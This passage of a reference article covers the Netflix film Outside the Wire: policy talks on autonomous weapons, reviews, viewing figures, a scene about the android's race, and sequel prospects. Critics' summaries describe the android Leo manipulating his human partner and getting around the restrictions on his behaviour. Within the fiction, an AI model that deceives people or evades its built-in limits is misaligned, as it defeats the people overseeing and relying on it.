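Governments have not settled how much autonomy a weapon may have. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to two more years of talks on a possible accord about autonomous weapons but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted such a commitment, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. It also mentions growing alarm over the use of these weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere. American policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an official description of "appropriate" as a flexible term, so it is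 hard to say whether a Gump would comply. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon was updating the policy. A Senate committee had meanwhile approved a draft law with requirements closer to the film's plot. Autonomous weapons would need fail-safes that let people take manual control, and the military could not use AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

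## How critics, audiences and the cast judged the film

Most critics thought *Outside the Wire* was mediocre, but very many people at least started watching it. On the review site Rotten Tomatoes, 37 per cent of 90 reviews were favourable as of June 2026, and the critics' average mark was 4.9 out of 10. Metacritic, a similar site that uses fewer publications, gave the film 45 out of 100 based on 15 reviews.

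Rotten Tomatoes sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable, so 37 per cent means that about 33 of the 90 critics recommended the film. A mild recommendation counts as much as a rave, and a film that every critic found just about worth watching would score 100 per cent. Metacritic gives each review a mark and takes a weighted average. Its 45 and the average of 4.9 are both slightly below the middle of the scale, so the reviews were less negative than 37 per cent might suggest.

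A site that sorts reviews into only two categories could easily separate two critics who nearly agree. Amon Warmann gave the film two stars out of five in Empire and wrote that it rarely rises above being a serviceable action thriller. Dennis Schwartz gave it a B-minus and called it "serviceable but forgettable."

The audience score is 53 per cent, from more than 1,000 ratings. In January 2021, Looper's *Outside The Wire 2* put it at 71 per cent and the critics' score at 36 per cent. Perhaps the first viewers were those who most wanted to see Mackie play a killer android, and later viewers were less keen. Neither audience score comes from a proper survey, since viewers choose whether to leave a rating.

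### How many people watched it

*Outside the Wire* was the most-watched title on Netflix over its opening weekend. It reached 66 million households in its first 28 days, more than any other Netflix film in the first quarter of 2021, according to GamesRadar's *Netflix reveals record spending plans and most watched movies and shows* (2021). Mediaweek's *Netflix reports 208m members, updates audience figures for biggest series* gives 62 million for the family comedy *Yes Day*. By Netflix's count, nearly a third of its 208 million members had watched *Outside the Wire*.

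Netflix defined "watched" generously, however. Netflix (2020) had told its shareholders that it would count a household once someone had chosen a title and played at least two minutes of it, which is less than 2 per cent of *Outside the Wire*. The company's previous rule required 70 per cent of a film, or about 80 minutes of this one, or 70 per cent of a single episode of a series.

Netflix said the change raised its figures by about 35 per cent on average. At that rate, *Outside the Wire* would have had roughly 49 million households under the old rule. The true number was probably lower, because the average includes series, and it is much easier to watch most of one episode than most of a two-hour film.

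The ratings company Nielsen measured minutes watched instead, and only in the United States. Next TV's *Disney Plus Establishes Presence on Nielsen Weekly SVOD Rankings with 'WandaVision'* reports that Americans spent 556 million minutes on the film in the week of 11 to 17 January, although it was available for only the last three days. The runner-up among films, *We Can Be Heroes*, had 316 million. Divided by the running time, the total for *Outside the Wire* equals about 4.8 million complete viewings. Netflix now calculates its own figures this way, as it explains in *What We Watched the Second Half of 2025* (2026). With this method, people who give up after two minutes hardly affect the result.

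What's On Disney Plus' *WandaVision Makes The Nielsen Top 10 Streaming Chart Once Again* lists 553 million minutes for the following week. Daily viewing had fallen by more than half, because this total covers seven days and the previous, slightly larger one covers fewer. The pseudonymous analyst Entertainment Strategy Guy, in *Nothing Compares to ‘Bridgerton’ in January*, still thought the film had held up unusually well for a Netflix release. It had a modest start, though, with Americans watching about 9 million hours in the opening week, compared with 16 million for *The Old Guard* and 18.5 million for *Extraction*, two Netflix action films from 2020.

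### What the critics objected to

Many reviewers liked the premise but thought the film wasted it. Roxana Hadadi of Polygon found the conclusion disappointingly tidy for a film that could have been far more challenging. Warmann was intrigued by some of the themes and praised both leads, but found the film an ordinary thriller. In the South China Morning Post's *Netflix movie review*, James Marsh gave it two and a half stars out of five and complained that it soon discards any deeper meaning for a generic race against time.

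Several critics thought the action wasn't good enough to make up for this. Marsh was underwhelmed by the fist fights and shoot-outs. The Spool's critic complained that quick cuts and a jittery camera hid Mackie's footwork, and that fog and dark corridors hid much of the rest. In the New York Times, Robert Daniels (2021) objected that in one skirmish, viewers can't tell where the soldiers are shooting, or at whom.

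Other critics found the film too familiar. Glenn Kenny wrote that it used almost every cliché, including a countdown in big red numbers at the climax. He also found the civil war conveniently vague and the names conveniently sinister. David Ehrlich of IndieWire gave the film a C. He called it a "Netflix movie of the week" and thought its premise was dangerously close to that of *Chappie*, a 2015 film about a police robot that learns to think for itself.

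The M0vie Blog's *Non-Review Review* (2021) compares one of Leo's lines to Sarah Connor's joke about sunblock when she predicts nuclear war in *Terminator 2*, which appears to be its model. Leo warns Harp that there will be no wedding in Palm Springs unless the guests wear "Factor 500 UV Protection". The cast never hid the influence of *Training Day*, so pointing out that resemblance is not much of a criticism. The blog's critic objects more persuasively that Leo proves unreliable so early that there is little suspense about whether Harp should trust him. The recruit in *Training Day* has good reasons to keep changing his mind.

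The writing could also be careless. Leo credits Harp with 56,000 flight hours, but The A.V. Club's *Netflix’s Outside The Wire is Training Day meets The Terminator* calculates that this would take more than 19 years of flying eight hours every day, and Idris, who plays Harp, was 29. The review also finds no clear reason why Sofiya, who has already executed a suspected traitor, lets Harp walk away when she has every reason to kill him. This is more damaging than the flight hours because Harp couldn't stop the launch if she killed him. Miles's objection to Leo's motives also concerns a decision that the whole ending depends on.

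Chelsea Steiner had the opposite complaint to Marsh's. Her Mary Sue review, *Outside the Wire Squanders a Fun Premise for Heavy-Handed Moralism*, gave the film one star out of five because she had come to see a robot soldier fight and got lessons about war instead. She wanted Leo to punch through walls, and The A.V. Club's critic guessed that he was only about 15 per cent stronger and faster than everyone else. The story gives a reason for this restraint, since the military built Leo to pass for a human. But it does little to answer Steiner's other complaint, that the film keeps stating obvious ideas, such as war being bad up close.

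In his two-star review, *In 'Outside the Wire,' a military officer meets an android warrior* (2021), Sean P. Means complained that someone, usually Mackie, repeatedly stops to explain the plot, which also stops the action. What to Watch's Phil Nickinson was more forgiving of the explanations because Harp has only just arrived and doesn't know what is going on.

A briefing is justified, but the film makes odd choices about what to explain. Leo introduces the mission with photographs, interactive maps and newsreel footage, while the restrictions on his own behaviour remain unclear. The M0vie Blog's critic noticed that Leo often mentions a restriction only to announce that he has already got around it. If viewers learned about the restriction earlier, they could try to guess how he would get around it, and the explanation would create suspense instead of interrupting it.

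Steiner and Marsh seem to want different films, one with more fighting and the other with more thought. Both could be right, because characters can discuss the ethics of drones at length without the film developing the idea, and their talk still leaves less time for action.

### What its admirers liked

Mackie got the most consistent praise, even from people who disliked the film. Steiner thought both Mackie and Idris were compelling but largely wasted. On his blog Denerstein Unleashed, Robert Denerstein credited Mackie with making an android one of the more intriguing characters. The Spool's critic liked the film best when the two leads talked to each other, and enjoyed Idris more once the early exposition was over.

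Daniels was an exception. He found Mackie's performance baffling and noted that Leo ends every order to Harp with an uncomfortable smile. The smile makes some sense for a machine that has learned to seem friendly. The A.V. Club's critic, however, saw nothing robotic in the performance and was grateful for the humour it brought to a dour film.

Jordan Hoffman's TV Guide review was one of the warmest, at three and a half out of five. He called Mackie "a murder tornado" in the fights and singled out a shot of Leo sliding down a roof on his side while firing a pistol, which he thought would have made a packed cinema applaud. He also admired how the writers gradually reveal the "command paradoxes" that Leo has to outwit, while The M0vie Blog's critic dismissed the same scenes as cheap surprises. Hoffman admitted he had almost lost hope before the film explained itself.

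Tom Meek wrote in Cambridge Day that much of the plot was heavy-handed, but he liked the big ideas and the two performances. He found the production values impressive and, unlike Daniels and The Spool's critic, thought the combat well choreographed. He also mentioned that human soldiers abuse the Gumps, which few other reviewers discussed. He thought this was worth considering, though the film doesn't explore it. Nickinson called the effects solid and the film fairly fun, but also described it as "a C-level Netflix movie".

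In We Are The Mighty, a site for military readers, the Marine veteran Jos Joseph praised the film more for its subject. He thought it captured how modern war spreads beyond a clear front line and leaves soldiers with few black-and-white choices. He wrote that he sometimes forgot which of the two men was the robot. His praise is good evidence that the moral confusion felt familiar to someone who had served in Iraq, but weaker evidence of the film's technical accuracy, which Parakilas criticised in The Diplomat.

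A few critics have since written favorably about the film. In *Captain America*, a feature for Sci-Fi Bulletin, Alasdair Stuart included it among Mackie's roles that deserve to be better known. He also noted that a Russian-sponsored war in Ukraine seemed far more like science fiction when the film came out than it does now.

### Leo's appearance

As he and Harp walk through a forest, Leo says he isn't a "blond-haired, blue-eyed, all-American peckerwood" because a Black face conveys neutrality. He calls this "psyops" (psychological operations), meaning attempts to influence what people think and do.

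Mackie drew on his own travels to defend the idea to Feldberg. He said that Black people "are loved everywhere around the globe" except in America, which hasn't acknowledged its history. He argued that Leo can therefore walk into rooms where people would instantly take a blond, blue-eyed man for an American and might want to kill him.

The claim about being loved everywhere is much too broad, since Black people face racism in many other countries, including European ones. The narrower claim, that foreigners are slower to identify a Black man as American, is more plausible, but it doesn't help Leo much in the film. He is an American officer travelling with another American through a war zone in Ukraine, so few people who meet him would need to guess his nationality from his face.

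Several critics wanted the film to do more with the scene. The Spool's critic complained that it never explains why a Black face would convey neutrality, and The M0vie Blog's critic complained that it never considers how surreal the explanation is. Meek found Leo's question provocative but unexplored. Kenny thought race was a red herring that doesn't matter even as a metaphor. Nickinson took the line about blond hair as a small dig at Captain America, the Marvel hero whose shield Mackie's character had recently received.

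The scene works better as part of Leo's manipulation of Harp. Leo needs Harp's trust when he tells him that the military designed his face to win people's trust. Harp is also Black, so the conversation gives them a bond that they don't share with most of the officers they meet. The film doesn't confirm that Leo intends this, but it fits his habit of telling Harp the truth when it is useful.

The exchange was probably a late addition, since Håfström told SYFY WIRE that the script originally left everyone's race open, and a joke about the Pentagon choosing a Black face makes sense only with a Black actor as Leo. In Blavity's *Outside the Wire stars Anthony Mackie and Damson Idris*, Mackie recalled seeing a huge opportunity for a young Black actor to work alongside him.

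Idris said he and Mackie didn't discuss race during the shoot, and he found it refreshing that the characters became "two soldiers", not "two Black soldiers". They decided only afterwards that nobody had done this before. Earlier war films had featured several Black leads, including *Red Tails* (2012), about the Tuskegee Airmen of the Second World War, but that film is about Black servicemen proving themselves to a segregated military. Harp and Leo have other problems, and apart from the conversation in the forest, the plot would hardly change if actors of another race played them.

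### Hopes for a sequel

Mackie wanted to make more films about Leo. "The whole idea was for this to be a franchise," he told Forbes, as quoted in Landmark Cinemas' *Outside the Wire's Anthony Mackie wants Marvel-style franchise*. He compared Leo to Marvel's Winter Soldier, an assassin whose handlers wake him whenever they need him and tell him what he has missed. Mackie imagined spin-offs set at any point in the timeline, including one about the first version of the android, so Leo's destruction wouldn't be much of an obstacle.

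Within days of the release, Looper considered a sequel unlikely. Netflix had to decide whether enough people had watched to justify the cost of another film, and this one had stayed at number one for only a few days. Looper's writer also searched for memes about the film and found none.

The comparison with *Extraction* supports that caution. According to What's on Netflix's *Every Old Viewing Statistic Netflix Released (Number of Accounts Watched)*, Netflix reported 99 million households for *Extraction* on the same two-minute measure, 50% more than for *Outside the Wire*. *Extraction* has had one sequel, and Lee (2026) announced the cast of another in April 2026 in *Chris Hemsworth, Idris Elba, Golshifteh Farahani Will Return for 'Extraction 3'*. *Outside the Wire* seems to have had no sequel.
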